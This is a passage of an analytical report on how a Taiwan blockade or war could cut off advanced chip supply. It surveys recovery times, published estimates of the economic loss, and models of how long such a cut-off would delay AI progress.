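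**Plants restart after a long blockade.** Engineers would need stable electricity and water before they could clean and recalibrate the machines, replace expired chemicals and run test wafers. Samsung's Austin plant took about six weeks to recover and Naka about six months, but no advanced chip cluster the size of Taiwan's has been shut for months. A new wafer then spends about three months in the fab, and Epoch AI estimates that another 16 weeks pass between the finished logic die and the shipment of the AI chip. Adding these times together, new chips would ship at a normal rate about 8 to 13 months after power returned. Stored dies could be packaged and shipped sooner. Recovery could take well over a year if fabs were damaged, the grid was unreliable or many engineers had left.

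If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed and other countries rebuilt the capacity, fabs elsewhere would supply the first replacement chips. TSMC's Arizona fabs could contribute as soon as companies found a way to package their dies outside Taiwan, and Samsung and Intel might deliver redesigned chips in one to three years. New fabs would probably need three to five years to reach volume production, even with faster permits, and would compete with one another for EUV machines and experienced staff. Returning to Taiwan's earlier output of AI chips might therefore take five to eight years. That range is a judgement based on peacetime projects, and recovery would take longer if a wider war also disrupted supplies of memory from South Korea and chemicals from Japan.

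## Economic models: what a cut-off would cost

Rebuilding Taiwan's chip output could take years, but most estimates of the economic damage cover only the first twelve months. These estimates range from under 3% to over 15% of world output for a blockade or a war. The size of the loss shows how much harm better preparation might prevent. It also affects how long AI would slow down, because companies hit by a deep slump might not be able to afford chips when supply returned.

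### How a cheap chip can stop an expensive machine

Suppose a factory builds 1,000 machines a year, each with one $100 chip inside, and sells them for $10,000 each. (These figures are invented.) A cut-off takes away 60% of its chips, worth $60,000. If the factory can't replace the chips or build machines without them, it builds 600 fewer machines and loses $6 million in sales, a hundred times the value of the missing chips.

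The loss shrinks if the factory can make do with fewer chips, for instance by redesigning the machine. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a producer can use more of one input to make up for less of another. A common formula gives output as a share of normal:

Y = (s × C^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here s is the chips' share of costs (1%) and C is the share of chips still available (40%). All other inputs stay at their normal levels. As σ approaches zero, Y approaches C, and when σ is 1 the formula becomes Y = C^s.

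| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | $6 million |
| 0.1 | 33% | $3.3 million |
| 0.2 | 8% | $800,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | $150,000 |
| 1 | 0.9% | $90,000 |

Raising the elasticity of substitution from 0 to 0.2 cuts the estimated loss almost eightfold, so two economists who both think substitution is "hard" can estimate very different losses. The elasticity is probably close to zero in the first months. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that a company that switches to another chip must change its software and have the product recertified. Over several years, redesigned products and new suppliers would make substitution easier.

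Lost sales also differ from lost gross domestic product (GDP), which counts only the value each firm adds to what it buys from others. If the factory adds 40% of the machines' value, it accounts for $2.4 million of the lost $6 million and its suppliers account for $3.6 million. GDP falls by the full $6 million if those suppliers cannot sell their parts elsewhere, but by only $2.4 million if they find other customers at once.

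### Adding up the business at risk

The simplest estimates add up the business that depends on Taiwan without working out how much of it would survive. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a one-year halt would cost Taiwanese chip companies $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers up to $500 billion (Taipei Times, 2021).

The best-known estimate comes from Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, published in December 2022. The research firm estimated that a Chinese blockade stopping all of Taiwan's trade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of yearly economic activity at risk. Companies that use Taiwanese chips could lose $1.6 trillion in revenue, assuming each industry's losses match the share of its chips that come from TSMC. Another $565 billion is Taiwan's other trade. The remaining $270 billion is trade with China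 that would lose its financing, because banks would stop making the short-term loans that cover goods in transit. The US State Department shared a similar Rhodium figure of $2.5 trillion with its allies, according to investingLive's *US says conflict & a Chinese blockade of Taiwan trade would spark* (2022).

Rhodium leaves out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects, and calls its total a minimum for the activity at risk. Lost GDP could still be lower than that total, because the total counts company revenue. Revenue includes the cost of parts bought from other companies, so it overstates the value each company adds.

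*The cost of conflict* (Teer, Ellison and de Ruijter, 2024), a study for the Dutch parliament by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), takes its world totals from Rhodium and Bloomberg, so it does not independently confirm those figures. It adds an analysis of how crises of different lengths would affect Dutch and European interests. In 2022 ASML earned 38% of its sales in Taiwan, 29% in South Korea, 14% in China and 5% in Japan. An invasion lasting more than 180 days would end sales to Taiwan and China and probably disrupt the rest. A blockade of more than four weeks would stop sales to Taiwan and put those to China in doubt. If China blockaded the island on and off, for four days to two weeks at a time, the main effects would be more expensive shipping and higher inflation, although even a short power cut could damage the fabs.

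### From missing chips to lost GDP

To estimate lost GDP, economists often start from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. They cut the output of industries that run short of chips, then calculate the resulting losses for suppliers, such as metal producers when car plants slow down. A related technique, called extraction, removes a region or industry from the table and recalculates the output of the rest. Zhang, Ye and colleagues apply a version of extraction to a high-intensity war across the strait, and allow firms to adjust to the shock.

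Bloomberg Economics, the news company's research arm, combines input-output tables with estimates of trade barriers and a shock to financial markets. In January 2024 it put the first-year loss at about $5 trillion for a blockade and $10 trillion for a war. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) equates these losses to 5% and 10% of world GDP. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* gives the war figure more precisely as 10.2%, and reports that Bloomberg assumed US allies would join severe sanctions on China in that scenario.

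Bloomberg Economics (2026) revised these estimates in February. In the new blockade scenario, no chips leave Taiwan for a year, which removes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. Output of advanced electronics falls by 60%, and output of cars and other products that use older chips falls by 30%. The US and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, US allies and China put 25% tariffs on each other's, and financial markets suffer a moderate shock. World GDP falls by 5.3%, or about $5.9 trillion.

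In the war scenario, the US fights China, and China also stops exporting its own chips. Outside China, output of advanced electronics falls by 75%, and output of other products that need chips falls by 65%. Trade between the US and China ends, ports across East Asia lose capacity, and the market shock is about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The loss is $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP. The dollar figure is higher than in the 2024 estimate and the percentage is lower because the world economy has grown.

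Bloomberg assumes both scenarios last a year so that they can be compared, although it thinks a war of a few months is plausible and expects a blockade to end much sooner. The war estimate excludes nuclear weapons and strikes on the American or Chinese homeland. The estimate for the US also leaves out the loss of Chinese critical minerals and magnets.

Two other estimates cover similar events. In 2022 the consulting firm McKinsey wrote a confidential report for the Semiconductor Industry Association. Mickle disclosed it in the New York Times in February 2026, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. McKinsey estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. These figures call for caution because the method and the length of the cut-off remain unpublished, and because the Biden administration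 encouraged the report while seeking subsidies for American fabs. The Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP), a think tank, estimates on its website Vision of Humanity that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion in its first year, or 2.8% of world output.

| Economy | Blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | Blockade (IEP) | Loss of Taiwan's chips (McKinsey) | US–China war (Bloomberg Economics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
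| World | 5.3% | 2.8% | – | 9.6% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | nearly 40% | – | 40% (assumed) |
| China | 8.9% | about 7% | 16% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | – | 11% | 6.6% |
| South Korea | – | – | – | 23% |
| Japan | – | – | – | 14.7% |
| European Union | – | – | – | 10.9% |
| India | – | – | – | 8% |
| United Kingdom | – | – | – | 6.1% |

Germany might lose around 14% in a war and France 6.5%, according to figures that The Public's *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU* attributes to Bloomberg. The Duke Center for International Development expects turmoil even in commodity exporters that trade little with Taiwan, such as Chile and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

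Bloomberg's estimate that a blockade would cut Taiwan's GDP by 12.5% looks too low. In CSIS's blockade model, power shortages shut most of the island's economy within months. If that shutdown lasted most of a year, GDP would almost certainly fall by more, so IEP's figure is more believable for a total blockade. The world's loss depends less on how much of Taiwan's economy shuts down, since Bloomberg already assumes that no Taiwanese chips arrive.

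### The assumption that matters most

In both of Bloomberg's scenarios, industries that use chips cut their output in proportion to the missing supply, as the factory above did when it lost 600 machines. Bloomberg Economics noted in 2024 that other countries might make more chips and manufacturers might find workarounds, which would reduce the loss.

The loss could also be larger. Suppose every machine needed five different chips and three of them came only from Taiwan. The factory could then build none of its 1,000 machines, even though it still had 40% of its chips. Supply-chain specialists call a part that can stop production in this way a "golden screw". When Bloomberg assumes that all production using chips stops, its estimate of the loss from a war rises from 9.6% to more than 15% of world GDP. In 2024, the same assumption raised its estimate from 10.2% to 14%.

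The 2021 chip shortage suggests that substitution is hard at first. Rhodium Group reports that average car production fell by about 13% in Europe and nearly 20% in Germany that year. Carmakers lacked particular chips and could not use the ones other customers were buying.

Stockpiles would delay the damage, but estimates of their size differ. Bloomberg expects inventories to run out within weeks, while McKinsey found that many of the largest US technology companies had enough chips for several months. In a two-month blockade, those companies might have to stop work if Bloomberg is right, but could continue if McKinsey is.

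### Models in which buyers find other suppliers

Companies in trade models can look for new suppliers and customers, so the estimated losses are usually smaller. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) simulates the closure of major sea passages, using trade among 87 economies and 50 industries. Each closed route keeps a tenth of its normal sea traffic. Ships can take a detour where one exists, and buyers who lose a supplier shift their orders to the suppliers they can still reach, in proportion to what they already bought from each. Some of the displaced trade never recovers.

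Veetil and Vemmarath find that closing the Strait of Malacca, the Korea Strait and the waters between Taiwan and the Philippines together would cost about 0.4% of world GDP. Closing the Strait of Hormuz alone would cost about 2.8%, because ships have no way round it. The East Asian figure is compatible with Bloomberg's 5.3% because it measures the cost of blocked shipping with almost no loss of chips. Most Taiwanese chips leave by air, and Veetil and Vemmarath assume that air cargo stays at its normal level. They also omit finished goods, sanctions and financial panic.

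A second working paper, *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), examines a break in trade between the US and China. In its model, the US loses nothing if companies replace all the lost trade, 0.18% of economic activity if they replace 90% of it, and 1.12% if they replace 40%. Assuming the same replacement rate for every product is crude, because some Chinese goods, such as rare-earth magnets, have few other suppliers.

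Lin Jones and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission estimated in 2023 that a major disruption would raise US prices for logic chips by 59%, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025). For the factory in the example, that would add $59 to the cost of a $10,000 machine, and the factory would keep building them. The estimate makes sense if buyers willing to pay can still get chips. It is of little use for a cut-off in which the right chip is unavailable at any price, as nearly all frontier AI processors would be in the first year.

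### Chips, ships, sanctions and finance

Bloomberg attributes the world's loss in a blockade largely to missing chips and, to a lesser extent, to trade tension. The loss cannot be split exactly between the two because Bloomberg's method counts only the larger shock in each industry. Suppose a chip shortage would cut a country's car output by 65% and lost exports would cut it by 30%. The method counts a fall of 65%. Supplying the missing chips would still leave a fall of 30%, so the chip shortage accounts for 65 points if measured on its own, or 35 if measured by how much output supplying the chips would restore.

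Several results suggest that shipping matters much less. More than a fifth of the world's seaborne trade, worth $2.45 trillion, passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, but most of the ships carrying it could sail east of the island using slightly more fuel, according to *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). Veetil and Vemmarath's figure of 0.4% is consistent with this. A war that closed ports in China, Japan and Korea would cost far more, because ships can't get around a port closure by taking another route.

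Sanctions would come mostly with a war or a long blockade. The Atlantic Council and Rhodium estimated that full sanctions on China by the Group of Seven rich democracies would cost about $3 trillion, as Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post. Adding this to Bloomberg's $10.6 trillion would count much of the same damage twice, because Bloomberg's war scenario already ends US–China trade.

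Financial losses would come first. CSIS's *Scared Strait* argues that the market reaction to a conflict would initially far exceed the effect of any financial sanctions. According to the paper, financial distress would substantially harm the real economy only if the crisis dragged on. Bloomberg warns that its model may understate the shock because share prices now depend so heavily on optimism about AI.

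A year-long blockade would probably reduce world output by several per cent through the loss of chips alone, and by well under one per cent through disrupted shipping. In a war, the other sources of economic loss would grow and overlap, and the effect of losing the chips would be harder to isolate.

Averaging the headline figures would hide differences in what they measure and assume. Rhodium counts business at risk, while Bloomberg and IEP count lost GDP. Rhodium also used the old figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, while Bloomberg's revision uses 62%. The HCSS and Chatham House figures repeat Bloomberg's, so including them would count one estimate several times. Multiplying any of these estimates by five would not give the cost of a five-year cut-off, because companies would run out of their stocks of chips in the first year but find more substitutes later.

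### China's own losses

Estimates of China's loss range from about 7% to 17% of GDP. Bloomberg's 2024 estimate for a war was 16.7%, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Costly Conflict*. The 2026 revision lowered it to 11%. A likely reason is that the new version assumes Chinese factories keep the chips that Beijing stops exporting. Their chip supply falls by 30%, while factories elsewhere lose at least twice that share. China would still lose a larger share of its GDP than the US in every estimate that covers both.

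In a chapter for Greitens and colleagues, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium examine when these costs would arrive, considering a quarantine that lasts several weeks and ends after American warships escort merchant ships through it. Chinese factories could draw on their stocks of chips, and the mainland ports along the strait handle only about 5% of China's seaborne cargo. The largest early effect would be investors pulling money out of Chinese shares and bonds, perhaps tens of billions of dollars a week during intense fighting. China's central bank could probably manage these outflows.

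Wright and Vest expect costs to jump once investors begin to think a major war is likely. Exports equal about 20% of China's GDP and support 13% of its jobs, and domestic spending is too weak to make up for losing them. A major war would probably bring near-total embargoes and sanctions on Chinese banks. Even after a short crisis, foreign companies would move some production out of China, so its economic losses would continue after the crisis ended.

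Their analysis implies that the prospect of economic loss restrains Beijing most in a limited conflict, where it could still back down. A government that had decided on a major war would already have accepted that loss. A large estimate of China's loss is therefore weaker evidence against a deliberate invasion than it first appears.

### What a slump would do to AI investment

In their spending plans for 2026 and 2027, AI companies assume that chips will arrive. If a conflict began late in 2026, they would already have spent much of that year's money, so it would mainly reduce spending in 2027. TSMC's ten largest customers had a combined market value of $14 trillion when Bloomberg Economics published its revision. Bloomberg Economics lists a market crash and a slump in investment among the costs its model could miss.

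During a total cut-off, lack of money would hardly reduce computing capacity further, because there would be almost nothing to buy. AI companies can install no more chips than factories supply, and no more than they can afford. Suppose they had planned to buy 100 units of chips a year, and the supply was 5 in the first year, 40 in the second and 90 in the third. If a slump meant they could afford only 60 a year, they would install 5, 40 and 60. The slump would reduce installations only in the third year, by a third.

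It could also slow the recovery of supply. Most of TSMC's planned investment for 2026 was for capacity that would open after 2027. Samsung and Intel would need to raise large sums for new fabs while share prices were low and lenders were nervous. Data-centre developers would also have loans to repay on buildings they had no chips for.

Tension between countries could reduce investment even without fighting. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models how advances in AI attract foreign capital. In the model, geopolitical friction cuts the peak inflow by 40%, or by 25% to 55% under other assumptions. The model is not about Taiwan and covers only foreign capital, so the 40% is not a forecast of total AI spending.

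Other effects would work in the opposite direction. Chips already installed would become scarce, so their owners could charge more to rent them out, if customers were still willing to pay during a recession. Investors who expected a long shortage would have a strong reason to fund any fab that could end it. Large technology companies could keep buying chips with profits from their older businesses, while developers that depend on raising new money every year would find it harder to continue. Governments that saw AI as a matter of national security might pay for chips and fabs that private investors would not.

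## Models of AI progress: how long the delay would be

If the supply of advanced chips were nearly cut off, AI companies would still have their researchers, trained models and working data centres, but their computing capacity would barely grow. The length of the delay to transformative AI would depend on how much of each year's progress comes from added compute, and on how much researchers could still achieve with the compute they had.

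### From compute growth to longer tasks

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially in those years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the horizon would change if compute grew more slowly.

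Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect on training as doubling C. The derivation has four steps.

1. The horizon depends on effective compute, A × C. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
2. Experiments produce better algorithms, but ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where λ measures the returns to more experimental compute and β how quickly ideas get harder.
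3. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate where E^λ and A^β rise equally fast. That rate is (λ/β) × growth of E.
4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate g. Then growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, slightly under half of progress comes from better algorithms, which themselves depend on growing experimental compute.

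Step 2 assumes that neither more human researchers nor AI systems doing research can speed up algorithmic progress. This rules out a self-sustaining loop in which AI improves its own software ever faster on the same chips, so the result holds only until such a loop begins. Including human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

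### The Llama and Qwen test

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models that share the same algorithms but differ in compute. They used several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both model families. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's horizons from its scores on other tests.

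A single slope explained 91% of the variation among 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between model families and between tests. The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models grew. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it is based on only two model families, and some flattening remained. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the fit improved to 97% and the forecast delays became much longer.

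Newer data fit the theory less well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With γ at 0.45 and λ/β at 0.95, quadrupling compute every year gives a doubling time of just under seven months. A doubling time of four months would need another source of progress, such as new training methods or AI help with research. That source might continue during a cut-off, so strict proportionality probably overstates the delay.

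### A forecast with slower spending

Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's projection of its computing costs up to 2030, as reported by The Information. On that projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would first complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

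Harder milestones are delayed more because they come after more years of slow growth. The delays also depend heavily on γ. AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks two years late if γ is constant and seven years late if γ falls as estimated from the Llama and Qwen data.

The four-year delay in this forecast doesn't apply to a chip cut-off, though the formula can be used for one. The forecast assumes only that a company's spending grows more slowly, and OpenAI's compute still increases every year. In a cut-off, its compute would almost stop growing within months, and companies would respond in ways the forecast leaves out, such as taking over chips from other users.

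### A three-year cut-off, worked through

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has been growing 2.5 times a year, close to the rate at which chip sales have grown since 2024. Then exports stop, and for three years new chips arrive at a constant tenth of the former rate. Just before the cut-off, new chips were adding about 92% of the existing stock per year (the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92). At a tenth of that rate, the stock grows by 9% in the first year and 27% over three years.

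At the old pace, the industry needed about three months to add 27% to its compute. If progress is strictly proportional to compute growth, three years bring about three months of progress, and the delay is about 2.7 years. If half of progress comes from better algorithms and continues unaffected, the three years bring about 1.6 years of progress, and the delay is about 1.4 years.

| Assumption | Delay if progress is proportional to compute | Delay if half of progress is algorithmic and unharmed |
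|---|---|---|
| 10% of the former flow continues | 2.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 5% continues | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1% continues | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 5%, 20% and 40% in successive years | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 10% continues, and a fifth of working chips fail each year | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 10% continues, and the five leading labs raise their share of the stock to 80% | 1.9–2.2 years | 1.0–1.1 years |

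The rows for 1% and 5% use the surviving share estimated from production records. They differ little from the first row because all three flows are tiny compared with normal growth. Developers outside China would be near the 1% row, since Huawei would make most of the surviving chips. The fourth row is a guess at how other foundries might fill part of the gap. Even those foundries would face a tighter supply of memory, because Micron makes some of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*.

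The choice between the two columns matters far more than the surviving share does. Both columns are simplifications, and step 2 of the derivation suggests something in between. When compute stops growing, researchers still have their existing machines, so they keep finding improvements. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, and they no longer get more machines to compensate, so algorithmic progress slows gradually.

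How quickly algorithmic progress slows depends on λ. If λ is 1, progress falls to about half its normal speed after a year of flat compute and to about a quarter after three years. If λ is 0.5, it falls to about 70% after one year and 40% after three. Over a three-year cut-off, with a tenth of the flow continuing, researchers would make 1.5 to 2 years' worth of algorithmic progress. Combining this with the small growth in training compute gives a delay of about two years, which is a better central estimate than either column.

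The delay could still change after exports resumed. If the fabs restarted at their old output and expanded at their old rate, the compute stock would follow its former path about three years late. Algorithms would eventually fall behind by about the same amount, because researchers would already have found the easier improvements. A milestone reached soon after the restart might be two years late, and one reached much later might be almost three years late. New fabs built elsewhere during the cut-off would shorten the delay.

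Chips sold but not yet installed would keep the stock of installed chips growing for the first three to six months. This would postpone the slowdown but not shorten it, because the first chips made after production restarts would also take a few months to install.

The same arithmetic gives very different delays for the three recovery paths. A six-week quarantine would cause little delay, because the fabs would lose almost no output. A long blockade followed by repairs might stop the supply of new chips for a year and a half, which implies a delay of about 9 to 18 months. If the fabs were destroyed and output rose evenly from 5% of its old level in the first year to 100% in the sixth, the delay at the end would be 2.3 to 4.5 years. A delay of several years would therefore require the loss of the fabs, or a blockade far longer than any that CSIS simulated.

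### Moving existing chips to frontier training

A shortage would give the leading developers a strong reason to take over chips that other companies now use. At the end of 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. That was 38% to 51% of the compute then operating. Raising their share to 80% would have given them as much additional compute as six to ten months of growth at 2.5 times a year. At OpenAI's recent growth rate of fourfold a year, the same gain would equal four to six months of growth.

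Such transfers already happen in peacetime. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise expects large companies to keep increasing their compute in the near term by taking a bigger share of existing chips. It cites an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time.

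Developers could also reallocate the compute they already have. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Moving half of the customer share to research would increase research compute by 50%, equivalent to about five months of growth at 2.5 times a year. But OpenAI would lose revenue when it was already hard to raise money. It could also make its final training runs larger by running fewer experiments, though it would then find fewer new methods.

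These gains come only once, and they will be smaller by the time of a war in the late 2020s because the leading labs are already absorbing the rest of the existing chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the industry have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the supply of new chips were cut off at that point, they would have few chips left to take over.

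### Worn-out chips and lost investment

AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for governments to monitor chip production. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, a flow of 10% would not quite replace them, and the stock would shrink by about 2% over three years. The table shows the effect if a fifth failed each year.

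Actual losses would probably be lower at first. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more calculations for the same electricity, and in a cut-off they would have no newer ones to buy. Most of the stock is also less than two years old. Wear would matter more in a cut-off lasting five or six years, especially if spare server parts also came from Taiwan.

Lost investment would add little to the delay while chips were unavailable. In the earlier example of a slump, supply recovers to 5%, 40% and 90% of its old level in successive years, but companies can afford only 60% in the third. This adds less than two months to the delay by the end of that year. A lasting loss of confidence would add more. If compute grew at half its old rate for the next five years, and AI progress were strictly proportional to growth in compute, the delay would be another two and a half years longer,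 almost as much as the cut-off itself would add.

### Could automated research replace missing chips?

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. If they became good enough at it, progress might accelerate even with a fixed number of chips, which is roughly what a cut-off would leave. Whitfill and colleagues excluded this possibility, and economists have since tried to estimate how likely it is.

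Tadepalli separates two ways in which better AI speeds up research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Better capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, and better efficiency alone leaves the work waiting on tasks that only people can do. Progress accelerates on fixed compute only if both returns exceed 1:

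Return on efficiency = λη/β

Return on capability = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here λ measures the returns to research effort and β the growing difficulty of finding ideas, much as before. A 1% improvement in the technology raises research per unit of compute by η% and lowers the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The elasticity σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another.

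Tadepalli estimates from recent data that the return is 3.45 on capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Most of the uncertainty that the data could resolve is about how fast efficiency is improving. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

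In reaching that 49%, Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and for training new models. A cut-off would limit all three uses at once, and they would compete for the same machines, so the 49% is not the chance that AI research would overcome a chip shortage.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful that AI progress can already accelerate without more compute or staff. In their calibration, it would do so if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities increased the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. They also find that the effect has been growing, so it may pass the threshold before a conflict begins.

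Even below the threshold, automated research would shorten the delay. AI help would partly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so algorithmic progress would slow less than in the worked example. But it would still slow, and the shortage of chips would delay larger training runs.

The main disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can substitute for research compute. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the fact that testing ideas at the frontier takes increasingly large experiments, the elasticity of substitution fell to about zero. In that case, a million AI researchers with a fixed set of machines would mostly wait for experiments to finish. They had limited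 data, especially on research compute and wages, and could not decide between the two models.

Researchers with scarce compute would look harder for methods that work at small scale, and AI systems could help them choose which experiments to run. But Cunningham and colleagues note that past algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and some improvements may show their value only in very large models. If small experiments are enough and AI can do most of the research, a three-year cut-off might delay transformative AI by only a few months. If large experiments are essential, the delay would be close to the strict estimate of 2.7 years, so an average of the two would describe neither case well.

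### A war that comes late

The delay also depends on how close developers were to transformative AI when exports stopped. Suppose they needed one more year of normal progress. If algorithmic progress were unharmed, they would reach transformative AI in about 22 months, a delay of ten months. Under strict proportionality, they could not reach it until after the restart and would be almost three years late. If they needed only three more months of progress, the chips already sold would probably be enough under either assumption.

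A cut-off in chip supply that began after developers had trained the decisive systems would be too late to delay their invention, but it could still delay their effects, because changing the world economy would require running a great many copies. Developers would then have to choose between using their chips to run those copies and using them to improve the systems further. Software that let each chip run more copies would ease the shortage, and a sufficiently capable AI could help to write it.

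A later war would probably cause a shorter delay. By 2029, AI is likely to be doing more of the research, less progress will remain to be made, and some advanced packaging may have moved to Arizona. The main factor that would lengthen the delay is that the leading developers will by then have fewer chips left to take over from other users.

### How a cut-off differs from a deliberate pause

Proposals to slow AI on purpose usually leave chip factories running, so a developer's total compute can keep growing during the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which compute quadruples every year. A developer that starts its capability research a year late can then follow its original schedule using an eighth of its compute instead of half.

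A developer could also use the extra chips to catch up. In Gan's scenario, research runs twice as fast with four times the compute, so a developer that returned to its old shares after a one-year pause would initially advance at about twice the planned speed and make up part of the delay.

A cut-off leaves no such reserve. If the compute stock grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would be almost 16 times larger after a three-year pause, but only 1.27 times larger after the cut-off in the worked example. Researchers might have saved up ideas they lacked the machines to test, and chip designers might have better designs ready for the first new wafers. Both would speed up the recovery, but far less than a 16-fold increase in compute would. Evidence that AI could quickly make up for a voluntary pause is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after the loss of Taiwan's fabs.

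### Published estimates of the delay from a war

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that war would delay AI able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour. The paper multiplies the probabilities of ten steps towards such AI by 2043, one of which is avoiding derailment by war. Assuming that AI is otherwise on course, the paper puts the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, with most of the risk coming from Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would delay the technology past the 2043 deadline at 75%. This gives a 30% chance of derailment.

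They expected an invasion to delay AI "by years", because TSMC's fabs would probably stop and production would be slow to move elsewhere. They also listed a way to lose TSMC's output without a war, if fear of one discouraged investment in Taiwan. They based their estimate of the chance of war mainly on other people's forecasts, then raised it because they thought rapid AI progress would give rivals a reason to attack.

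Critics of the essay thought it overrated TSMC's lead over Samsung and Intel and did not show how much of the 40% depended on a wider war. The reply was that AI could be developed without TSMC, but replacing its output would take a handful of years. If the technology was due in the last five or ten years before 2043, a delay of that length might have about an even chance of pushing it past that date. Putting that chance at 50% instead of 75% would lower the overall chance of derailment from 30% to 20%.

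Neither percentage measures the length of a delay. A one-year setback would count as a derailment if the technology had been due in late 2042, but a five-year setback would not if it had been due in 2030. The estimate is therefore of little use to anyone who expects transformative AI well before 2043. It also predates much of the recent progress in AI, though that progress affects the other nine steps more than the one about war.

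In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Sosis argues that most AI forecasts assume any conflict over Taiwan would be about AI, when Beijing could act for older political reasons before either government took advanced AI seriously. When many forecasters expected a rapid takeoff around 2027, there was little time for such a war to happen first. Some have since moved their median dates into the 2030s, leaving more time for one. Sosis accepts that forecasters may leave out outside shocks, but thinks they should then mention the omission and estimate how likely the shocks are.

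The post cites two recovery times for the chip industry, 20 months and 15 years, and recommends proper modelling of the effect on AI. The 15-year figure refers to microprocessor production of all kinds. Converting either figure into a delay to AI requires the assumptions about algorithms, reallocation and automated research described above.

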